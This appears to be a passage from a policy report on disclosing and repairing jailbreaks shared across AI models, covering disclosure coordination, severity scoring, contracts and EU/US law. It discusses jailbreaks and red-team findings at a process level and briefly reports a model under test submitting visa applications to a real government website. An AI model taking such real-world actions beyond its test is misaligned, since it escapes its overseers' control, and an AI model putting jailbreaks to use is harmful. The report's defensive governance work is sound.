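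All these methods are difficult to apply because honest hosts may differ for legitimate reasons, such as default settings or standing instructions, and a test that is too strict will wrongly flag them. A dishonest host can use that variation to avoid detection by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single answer can reveal this, and proposes a test that first allows for legitimate differences and then checks for any that remain unexplained.

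### What the slowest tenth adds

Suppose a developer releases a fix for a dangerous jailbreak. About 60% of the model's use goes through the developer's own servers and gets the fix at once. Another 30% goes through cloud hosts that take five days to apply it, and the last 10% goes through products that take 30 days.

| Share of use | Days until fixed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
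| 60% | 0 | 0 days |
| 30% | 5 | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 30 | 3 days |

The average exposure is 4.5 days, and the slowest products account for two thirds of it, although they are the smallest group. The developer could still truthfully announce that most customers were protected immediately. Persuading the cloud hosts to finish in four days instead of five would reduce the average by 0.3 days, while updating the slowest products in fifteen days instead of thirty would reduce it by 1.5 days.

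The average soon comes mostly from copies that never get the fix. If 1% of use stayed unfixed for a year, that alone would add more than three and a half days.

An average is a reasonable measure when the flaw endangers each product's own users, for instance by revealing their account details, but it is misleading when someone could use the model to attack others. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can find one slow host that is open to new customers and use it for the full thirty days, however quickly the other hosts acted. If the same jailbreak works on other developers' models, the delay can be longer still. For this kind of flaw, the developer should worry most about the slowest host that a stranger can sign up to, and much less about a slow product that serves only a bank's own staff.

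### When the fix does harm

Releasing a fix quickly is risky too, as Intel's faulty microcode for Spectre showed. Testing a model fix for one extra day before releasing it to anyone would raise the average exposure in the example from 4.5 days to 5.5. The extra day would be worthwhile if the fix might otherwise stop the bank's assistant from freezing stolen cards, but not if attackers were already using the jailbreak and the fix was easy to reverse.

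Safeguards can also change a product's quality without anyone noticing. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of AI coding agents on secured computer systems, recorded which model answered each request. Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed 29.9% of the requests to a fallback model, and at least one fallback answer appeared in 27.6% of the 801 trials. Anthropic had reported fallback in 20.9% of trials on the same benchmark. The tasks were technical and likely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so a bank's assistant should see far fewer switches. But a company that compared models on such work without logging which model answered could easily have credited or blamed Fable 5 for another model's answers.

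If false alarms are frequent, some customers will try to avoid them. A programmer whose debugging requests keep failing can switch to an open-weight model with no safeguards. A stricter fix could therefore leave more people using unprotected models, though no study cited here has measured how often that happens.

### How to tell that a remedy has arrived

The weakest evidence is an announcement that a fix exists. A statement from the bank's own host that it applied the fix at a certain time is better because it covers the copy the bank uses, but the bank still has to take the host's word for it. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers that serve their own models and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests. The provider chooses the model name returned with each answer, so that name isn't independent confirmation.

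Better proof is technically possible for a model's weights. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code. A customer who knows the corrected version's hash can check that the host is offering it. This check would not detect a missing classifier that runs separately from the model.

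Testing the finished product gives the most direct evidence of whether a fix has arrived. If the jailbreak used to work half the time, ten attempts in a row would all fail only about once in a thousand times without the fix, so ten failures are strong evidence that something has changed. Showing that the fix is very effective takes many more tests. An auditor needs about 300 blocked attempts in a row, chosen to represent the range of possible attacks, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would get through.

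However, a developer can't send a working jailbreak to every small software firm and expect it to stay secret. It could instead run the tests itself through each host. It could also publish a harmless phrase that the new classifier is built to block, much as antivirus companies use a harmless file to check that a scanner is working. The bank could safely try the phrase, though this would show only that the classifier was switched on. For outside auditors, terms of service can also be an obstacle. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict or could discourage independent testing.

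The software firm should test every route its product can take, including the fallback model and any backup cloud. Its logs should record which model answered, because a refusal from the fallback doesn't show that the main model has the fix. It should also repeat the tests from time to time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that a provider can change its filters or default settings without renaming the model, so a host that had the fix in March may not have it in June.

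## How should a flaw shared by many companies be reported?

Suppose a researcher testing the bank's assistant discovers a jailbreak, then finds that it works on models from three developers. Hundreds of products may use those models, but she can name perhaps a dozen. She has to decide whom to tell, in what order, on what terms, and when to publish. Manion told the Senate in 2018 that disclosure was largely a solved problem when it involved one researcher and one company, but was unsolved when many companies shared the flaw.

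### Whom to tell, and when to publish

The easiest course for someone who finds a shared flaw is to tell only the company whose product they were testing. FIRST warns that other companies with the same flaw may then stay unaware of it, and customers may not know when anyone has fixed it. A shared flaw can persist this way for years. Someone first noticed httpoxy, a flaw in the way many web servers run programs, in 2001. Others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how many products had it until a working attack turned up in 2016. Even when a fix is public, other companies may not copy it. One DNS server had a defence against a serious weakness in 1999, and people recommended the defence on public mailing lists, but many other DNS servers lacked it until somebody demonstrated an attack in 2008.

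FIRST suggests that the researcher, or the first company she tells, bring in a coordinator. This is an outside body that finds the other affected companies, passes messages between them and gives a technical opinion when they disagree.

CERT/CC, which often does this job, notifies companies in supply-chain order, starting with those that can remove the flaw at its source, then those that build on their products. It also warns large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure before publication, but only rarely, according to Manion's testimony. For the researcher's jailbreak, the three developers should be told first, because they can retrain their models or add a classifier. Cloud platforms that run their own copies should be next, along with integrators that have fine-tuned a model. A large bank or an ambulance service might be warned shortly before publication.

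CERT/CC may delay telling a company that normally publishes its fixes quickly, or leave it out. Manion also recommended shorter embargoes for larger groups of companies. Leaks are more likely in a larger group. Companies also work at different speeds, and the first to finish usually wants to announce its fix while the others are still exposed.

The researcher can announce that a flaw exists before publishing its details. On 28 April 2016, the developers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, announced that fixes for several serious flaws would arrive on 3 May. Users had five days to find affected machines and arrange for staff to update them, and attackers learned very little from the announcement.

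If the secret gets out early, CERT/CC advises everyone to end the embargo at once and publish whatever advice they have, even if a company can say only that it is working on the problem. It also advises against punishing suspected leakers. FIRST is stricter and suggests that a group could expel a member who leaks, as the Linux procedure for hardware flaws does.

### How Vultron would run the embargo

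CERT/CC is developing Vultron, a shared set of messages and rules that would let many organisations handle a flaw together. Householder (2023), in *Vultron Update*, describes the messages, and CERT/CC's *Process Implementation* compares negotiating an embargo to scheduling a meeting. The researcher's jailbreak might go through these steps:

1. She offers her report to CERT/CC, which accepts it, opens a case and invites the three developers to join.
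2. She proposes an embargo of 30 days. In Vultron, an embargo is simply a calendar entry with an end time.
3. Each developer accepts or rejects the proposal. One that rejects it can suggest a different date.
4. On day 20, a developer whose classifier is blocking too many harmless questions proposes an extension to day 45. The others can accept the new date or keep the old one.
5. Participants report changes as they happen, for example that a fix is ready or that somebody has seen an attack. If the jailbreak appears on a public forum, a participant sends a message that terminates the embargo.
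6. Once the embargo ends, everyone may publish. Vultron does not make them publish at the same moment, and CERT/CC has seldom found this to be a problem.

The system records whether each company knows of the flaw, has a fix ready and has deployed it. It also records whether the public knows, whether attack code is public and whether attacks have begun. Ideally, companies deploy their fixes before the public or attackers learn of the flaw.

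An embargo of this kind is weaker than an NDA, which is a contract and can carry penalties. According to CERT/CC, participants can refuse an embargo or leave it at any time, but they should be open with the others about their intentions. Because an embargo isn't a contract, it is easier to include companies whose lawyers would take weeks to approve one. However, it gives little protection against a participant that would profit from breaking the embargo.

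Householder lists deployers among the possible participants, so the coordinator could invite the bank, and the bank could decline. But the coordinator would need to know that the bank uses one of the three models. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* also warns that Vultron is not yet ready for production use, so for now the researcher would have to negotiate these steps by email or through CERT/CC's existing case system.

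### What is different about a jailbreak

The researcher may not know which model the bank's assistant uses or who else uses it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name. If a jailbreak in the bank's assistant also depends on the software firm's standing instructions, the developer might be unable to reproduce it.

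At least one shared jailbreak has prompted a public warning. CERT/CC published a notice listing eight affected services, all well-known AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It rated the jailbreak as low in severity on its own. An integrator that reached Claude through a cloud platform would have had to realise that the notice might also apply to its own product.

Deciding when the repair is finished is also difficult. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shares Anthropic's view that no model can be made perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. An embargo that lasted until a complete fix was ready might therefore never end. The participants could instead agree on a target, such as blocking 99% of a shared set of test prompts, and a date on which the embargo ends even if a participant misses the target.

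Experts disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google has said that it takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in under three weeks, which supports their view for a narrow jailbreak but is weaker evidence for one that works on many subjects and several developers' models.

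### The reporting channels in 2026

Barton-Cooper has found several serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes that paid researchers for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher had to be accepted, sign an NDA and submit work that the developer would grade by criteria she could not see.

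Those NDAs could stop a warning from reaching other companies. Anthropic's barred participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, even repaired ones, and OpenAI's covered all findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unclear whether a researcher who had signed one could report the same jailbreak to another developer. If not, signing with the first developer might leave the other two companies' users exposed indefinitely.

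Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relied on buttons inside its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI directed reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

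Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports because a record that they knew of a danger could help people sue them. Legal scholars have described that incentive, but there is no direct evidence that it explains this case. The reports could also have gone unanswered because a safety team was overworked.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Submitters are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a similar channel for other dangers. They think Anthropic opened the programme because of pressure after the US government's order, which seems likely given the timing.

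Their claim that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak needs a small qualification. In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it would also accept reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people had found on public forums. That helps someone who finds a jailbreak on social media, but not a researcher who has discovered one and kept it private.

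The wider survey by Longpre and colleagues found similar problems. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified harms in incompatible ways, so a researcher who wanted to warn several companies had to start again for each one. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

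### How severe is it?

Developers may respond differently to the same report if they disagree about how serious the flaw is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The five levels run from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

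The score combines four criteria. Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Breadth measures how many kinds of task or target it works on. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain it.

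Suppose the researcher's jailbreak makes a model search other people's web applications for security flaws. About half of the model's findings are wrong. She spent four months developing the technique and has told only the three developers, but anyone with her notes could use it in an afternoon.

| Criterion | The hypothetical report | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Finds some flaws that existing tools miss, but an expert has to discard the wrong answers | Raises it, though less than reliable answers would |
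| Breadth | Works on several types of flaw | Raises it |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs little skill with language models | Raises it substantially |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work and remains confidential | Adds nothing |

If existing tools could already find the same flaws, the capability gain would be zero. Scoring would stop there, and the report would be CJS-0 however easy the jailbreak was to use. A technique posted online would get the full score for discoverability. Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it. For example, they can raise it if no repair is likely soon or if the model finds a critical flaw in widely used software.

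The scale works less well for a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. None of the four criteria covers the number of companies affected, so the jailbreak could get the same score whether it worked on one model or ten. Each developer might also argue that its own model added no capability, because an attacker could get the same help by jailbreaking a competitor's. To prevent this, the assessors should compare the jailbroken model with tools and models an attacker could use without the jailbreak.

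Discoverability has a different weakness. A researcher who keeps quiet lowers her report's score, but someone else may still find the same jailbreak, as often happens with flaws in Linux.

Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, counts the companies affected when it scores a jailbreak. Under the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on the shares of tested developers and models that the jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that worked on three of five developers' models would score one point more out of ten for developers than one that worked on a single developer's.

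CNAS proposed its own four criteria in June, while Fable 5 was still offline:

| What the criterion measures | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the model's help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks or subjects the jailbreak covers | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get or repeat it | Discoverability and, in part, ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long task by an agent | No separate criterion | Depth |

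Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long automated task can do more harm than one that produces a single bad answer. CNAS's criteria also apply to biological and other dangers, while CJS covers only cybersecurity. But CNAS does not explain how to combine its criteria into a score.

Anthropic's draft names nobody to decide when a developer and a government disagree, so a better scale alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. CNAS would give the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA. CAISI has relevant expertise, but the NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a developer in dispute with the government would be unlikely to consider either agency neutral.

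Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This process would be cheaper than creating a new institution and would expose a company that repeatedly played down serious reports. It would not settle a disagreement between two developers that graded the same jailbreak differently.

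### Who should coordinate the response?

A researcher could leave developers to coordinate the response themselves, or ask an industry group, a government office or an independent clearinghouse to do it. These options differ in who learns of the flaw and who assesses it.

| Route | Who would hear privately | Who would judge severity | How the bank might hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own programme | The developer, and others if its terms allow | The developer | Through its cloud platform and software supplier |
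| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Probably each company | No direct route |
| Government office proposed by CNAS | US agencies and, when needed, developers | CAISI and the NSA | Public announcement |
| Independent clearinghouse | Affected developers and relevant governments | The clearinghouse, with outside experts | Public notice, or a warning passed on by an integrator |

A developer can usually act fastest, because it knows its own model and can test a repair immediately. It has less reason to check whether a competitor has the same problem. A good programme would at least leave the researcher free to check this herself, as Anthropic's cyber programme does.

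The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks and ways to block them. This could help a fix spread quickly among the largest developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for public information on how much the companies use the agreement. A small integrator cannot tell whether a warning about the model it uses has gone through the group, and a developer outside the group may not receive the warning at all.

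The government office that CNAS proposes would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other developers' models and decide what to publish. The testing would be particularly valuable because a researcher may not have access to every model. But CERT/CC's list of affected services included DeepSeek, from China, and Mistral, from France, and those developers might be reluctant to send details of their weaknesses to the NSA. Manion noted in 2018 that companies already worried about sharing flaws with governments that were both their customers and their regulators.

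The White House took a step towards central reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force had put an official in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Because an incident is something that has already happened, the process might miss reports that could prevent one, such as a researcher's report of a jailbreak that was found in a test and may not have harmed anyone yet. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that at the end of November companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after an incident.

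*Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a proposal from Nvidia and an industry alliance for sharing findings after breaches involving AI agents. The proposal has the same limitation for a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused.

### The case for an independent clearinghouse

In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes its main parts: researchers would submit standard reports and have legal protection for good-faith work, developers would run bounty programmes, and a Disclosure Coordination Center would route reports to everyone affected. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners, but Longpre warned that companies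 would have to change their policies for the plan to work.

FLARE-AI, which some of the same researchers released in July 2026, provides the reporting form. A researcher reporting a flaw says whether it has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. She must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI produces a report that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients based on the affected model, and lets her choose among them. She can also download the report and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, so a thief could not steal a large collection of reports on unrepaired flaws from it.

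Only a few organisations were receiving reports through FLARE-AI when it was released, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), although Longpre and colleagues described a choice of dozens of recipients. Researchers also still need a coordinator to negotiate an embargo or settle a dispute over severity, because the form does neither.

CERT/CC is the most obvious candidate. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review the FLARE-AI reports they receive and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with affected developers, other suppliers and integrators. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw a standard identifying number. If the bank's software firm keeps a list of the models in its products, it could match the notice to the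 assistant and call the bank.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to accept reports all year, grade them consistently, notify affected developers and relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models. The US government is considering a federal AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but an independent body could more easily include foreign developers.

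Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every flaw shared by several companies, and suggested a more formal network of national or independent coordinators instead. CERT/CC already works with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. A network would be slower to agree on a severity score, but a Japanese bank, for example, could deal with people who knew its suppliers and spoke its language.

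None of these proposals fully solves the problem of reaching deployers. Longpre and colleagues left to future work the question of flaws that spread through fine-tuning and other parts of the AI supply chain. A clearinghouse could ask each developer to warn its cloud platforms and direct customers, each platform to warn the integrators that use the model, and each integrator to warn its deployers. The coordinator would then not need to know that the bank existed. But every company would have to pass the warning on promptly, and each additional recipient could leak it.

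The warning the bank needs depends on what the jailbreak does. If criminals could use the assistant to plan attacks on other organisations, the developers and hosts can handle most of the response, and telling thousands of banks before a repair is ready would mainly increase the risk of the jailbreak leaking. If the jailbreak made the assistant reveal customers' account details, the bank would need to know at once. The notice could tell it to turn off access to account records until a certain date, without including any prompts an attacker could copy.

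## What do contracts and laws require when a hold is imposed?

A warning reaches the bank only if the developer, the cloud platform and the software firm each pass it on, and their contracts mostly don't require them to. The standard terms let a developer or platform suspend a model with little notice and hardly any compensation. EU law requires some companies to warn those downstream, but its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" uses and begin in December 2027. The United States relies mainly on voluntary cooperation, although in June 2026 it used an export control to stop a model.

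### What developers and cloud platforms promise

A software firm that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has two contracts, one with Anthropic and one with AWS. Anthropic sells the models under its own terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's customer agreement covers the platform and was last updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026). Either company can therefore cut off the firm's access.

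The table compares those two contracts with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the same refund rule from the agreement dated January 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | A risk to the service, a breach by the customer or its users, a legal ban, a material rise in cost, or the loss of a supplier | A legal requirement, a breach, or a "Security Emergency" | A security risk to AWS or others, possible legal liability, fraud, a material breach, or unpaid bills |
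| Notice | Reasonable efforts, with no fixed time | Reasonable efforts to warn first, but none where necessary | Immediate suspension on notice |
| Money | No liability for losses from a suspension | Fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise | Customer still owes charges from the suspension period and gets no service credits |
| General limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with some exceptions | 12 months' fees for the service concerned |

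The June 2026 suspension does not fit neatly under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which allow a suspension when the law prohibits Anthropic from providing the service "to Customer". The US order concerned foreign nationals, so an American bank with only American staff could argue that nothing prohibited Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could reply that it had no lawful way to serve anyone until it could check nationality, or that such checks would have materially raised its costs, which is a separate ground for suspension. The dispute would go to private arbitration, and few customers would find it worth the expense.

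OpenAI promised slightly more. In a security emergency, it would try to keep the suspension narrow, and it would help restore access once the customer had resolved the cause. The promise to help restore access suits problems the customer can fix, such as a stolen password, but a customer such as a bank cannot repair a jailbreak in another company's model.

AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using. But it owes only as much notice as is reasonably practicable in an emergency or when it has to comply with the law, which are the usual reasons for a safety hold. Google Cloud added a section called "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to its suspension clause in October 2024, so a firm that keeps a backup on a second cloud has to check a second set of rules.

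Customers with early access have the weakest rights. AWS's service terms, updated in May, allow it to suspend or end access to a preview at any time (AWS, 2026). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do not guarantee that a preview will run without interruption or ever become generally available. The trusted partners who get a restricted model first may therefore lose it and have no claim, even if their defences depend on it.

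The AWS terms also treat any information about a preview, including its existence, as confidential. An integrator that noticed a flaw in a preview model might need permission to tell the bank, unless a law required the warning. This is a poor rule for a product whose early users are supposed to find problems.

All three companies make the integrator responsible for its own customers. Anthropic's customers must tell their users that the model's factual statements may be wrong, and must keep those users within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules or causes a security emergency, and can suspend the user itself if the customer is slow. AWS requires customers to immediately suspend any user they know to be in breach, and may check Bedrock traffic for breaches of the model developer's rules. These clauses help a developer stop misuse several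 links down the chain, but they don't require the software firm to warn the bank about a dangerous flaw or an approaching suspension.

### What can the bank demand when its model disappears?

Suppose the software firm normally spends $5,000 a month on Claude through Bedrock and uses Bedrock for nothing else. Anthropic suspends the model for the last 18 days of a 30-day month. The bank spends $40,000 on extra telephone staff and wants the money back.

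The bank has no contract with Anthropic or AWS, so it has to claim against the software firm first. The firm can then try to recover the loss from Anthropic. Its fees to Anthropic over the past year were about $60,000, so the general limit on damages would be high enough to cover the bank's loss. But Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension that its terms allow, and it separately excludes indirect losses such as lost business.

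AWS offers credits for downtime. Under its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), customers receive a credit for all of the month's Bedrock charges in a region if availability there falls below 95%. If Bedrock itself had failed for those 18 days, it would have been available for only 40% of the month. The firm had paid $2,000 for the other 12 days, so it would have received a $2,000 credit, which it could use only on future bills.

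The firm is unlikely to get even that $2,000 after a safety hold. AWS counts a request as failed only if it returns error code 500, and a request for a missing model may well return a different code. Anthropic's own service returned 404 in June. If the firm stops sending requests, AWS counts that period as full availability. The agreement also excludes causes outside AWS's reasonable control, which probably include a government order to the developer.

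Prepayment can add to a customer's losses. A firm that has reserved capacity on Bedrock cannot cancel the commitment, and AWS's terms make no express exception for a suspended model. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), purchased credits expire after a year and are refundable only where the law requires it. OpenAI lets customers leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but they must decide within five business days and then give 30 days' notice. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer that ended its contract without "cause" immediately owed the rest of any minimum commitment. It is unclear whether a customer that left because an update weakened the service also owed this.

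So the software firm is in the worst position. It may owe the bank a working assistant and be unable to recover anything from its own suppliers. Its lawyers will want to copy Anthropic's suspension clause into the bank's contract, and the bank should resist. The bank could ask for notice within a set number of hours, a tested fallback, lower fees while the assistant is off, and the right to leave after a long suspension. It should also ask which model and host the product uses, so that it can recognise warnings that concern it.

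European banks have more bargaining power than most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical technology to cover notice of serious problems and an orderly exit. An AI assistant that freezes stolen cards might qualify as critical, but one that only explains overdrafts probably would not.

### What EU law requires of each company

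Under the AI Act, a bank's chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts is not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if the bank used it to decide whether a customer was creditworthy. Amendments in 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most assistants, have applied since August 2025.

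If the bank did use the assistant for credit decisions, the duties would fall as follows.

| Company | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm, as provider of a high-risk system | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers | December 2027 |
| Distributor of the high-risk system | Stop supplying a system it has reason to think breaks the rules, and make sure somebody corrects it | December 2027 |
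| Bank, as deployer | Suspend use if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, and tell the supplier and the authorities | December 2027 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Keep information on its abilities and limits up to date for companies that build on it | August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office | August 2025 |

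The software firm, as provider of the finished system, must tell deployers about a correction. The developer of the underlying model must supply documentation that lets the firm understand the model, but the Act sets no deadline for warning the firm about a new jailbreak. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the firm and its suppliers on the information and technical access the firm needs. The firm can use that agreement to ask for prompt warnings, though it may not have enough influence over a much larger developer to get them.

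Companies can also change roles. If the bank puts its own name on a high-risk assistant, or turns a general chatbot into a credit scorer, it can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. These could include warning others about a supplier's model that the bank has never seen.

The bank's duty to suspend is unusual because it applies even without an instruction from the developer. If the assistant started refusing loans because of applicants' ethnic origin, for example, the bank would have to stop using it for those decisions even if Anthropic, AWS and the software firm all left it running.

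Incident reports have firmer deadlines. The provider of a high-risk system generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds similar deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But a serious incident means harm has occurred, so a researcher's confidential report of a jailbreak would not normally count.

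Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and request that a developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After the June suspension, Anthropic asked for a power set out in law and tied to evidence, and the Commission's powers are closer to that. But the Commission would send its request to the developer, which would still have to get every cloud platform to carry it out.

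### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, it has required a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

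This is the closest thing in EU law to a right to be warned, but it may not help with a jailbreak. The Act covers products and any remote services they need, provided the manufacturer is responsible for the design of those services. The bank's app might qualify, but a model that another company runs in the cloud may well not. Also, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious person has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account does not clearly meet that test.

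The law also allows embargoes, because manufacturers need not report a flaw that nobody is exploiting. Intel argued that it had no need to report Spectre and Meltdown before hackers exploited them, and that argument would probably still work under this Act.

### Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord

American policy instead relies on developers to cooperate without a legal duty to do so. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order that took Fable 5 offline. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities ("covered frontier models").

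Under the framework, a developer can first ask the government whether its model is covered. The director of the NSA decides using classified tests, so a developer can't reliably work out the answer itself. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The public might wait much longer, because the order sets no date for a general release.

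The order lists no criteria for choosing partners and creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A small security company that officials rejected would therefore have little basis for challenging the decision. The order does direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

It is unclear how much of this has become routine. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 looked very similar, but it ran in June and July, before the framework was due. Anthropic and the government jointly review applicants to Anthropic's top tier, which is closer to joint selection. Neither arrangement proves that the formal framework is working as the order describes.

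The order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws that organisations find, and prioritise repairs. This could help with the thousands of reports that Mythos has produced. If five companies found the same flaw in a bank's payment software, the supplier could get one confirmed report instead of five. But the clearinghouse has no power under the order to make the supplier fix anything, and it is designed for software flaws, so a researcher who found a jailbreak would still need another way to report it.

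Alston & Bird, a law firm, emphasises that the framework is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or a requirement to get permission before releasing a model. But the order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export control. Within two weeks, Anthropic needed government approval to offer Fable 5 to foreign nationals, which was much like needing a licence to serve them.

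Companies made more voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with the president on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

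An outside auditor could usefully test whether a developer can suspend a model on every platform and reach every customer. It is too early to know whether the standards will require this. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host other companies' models, are also missing from those six. An audit of Anthropic alone would not show how quickly AWS could remove Claude from Bedrock.

### How an export control becomes a worldwide suspension

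Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule. A bank in Ohio with one Canadian engineer could therefore have a problem even if no data left the state.

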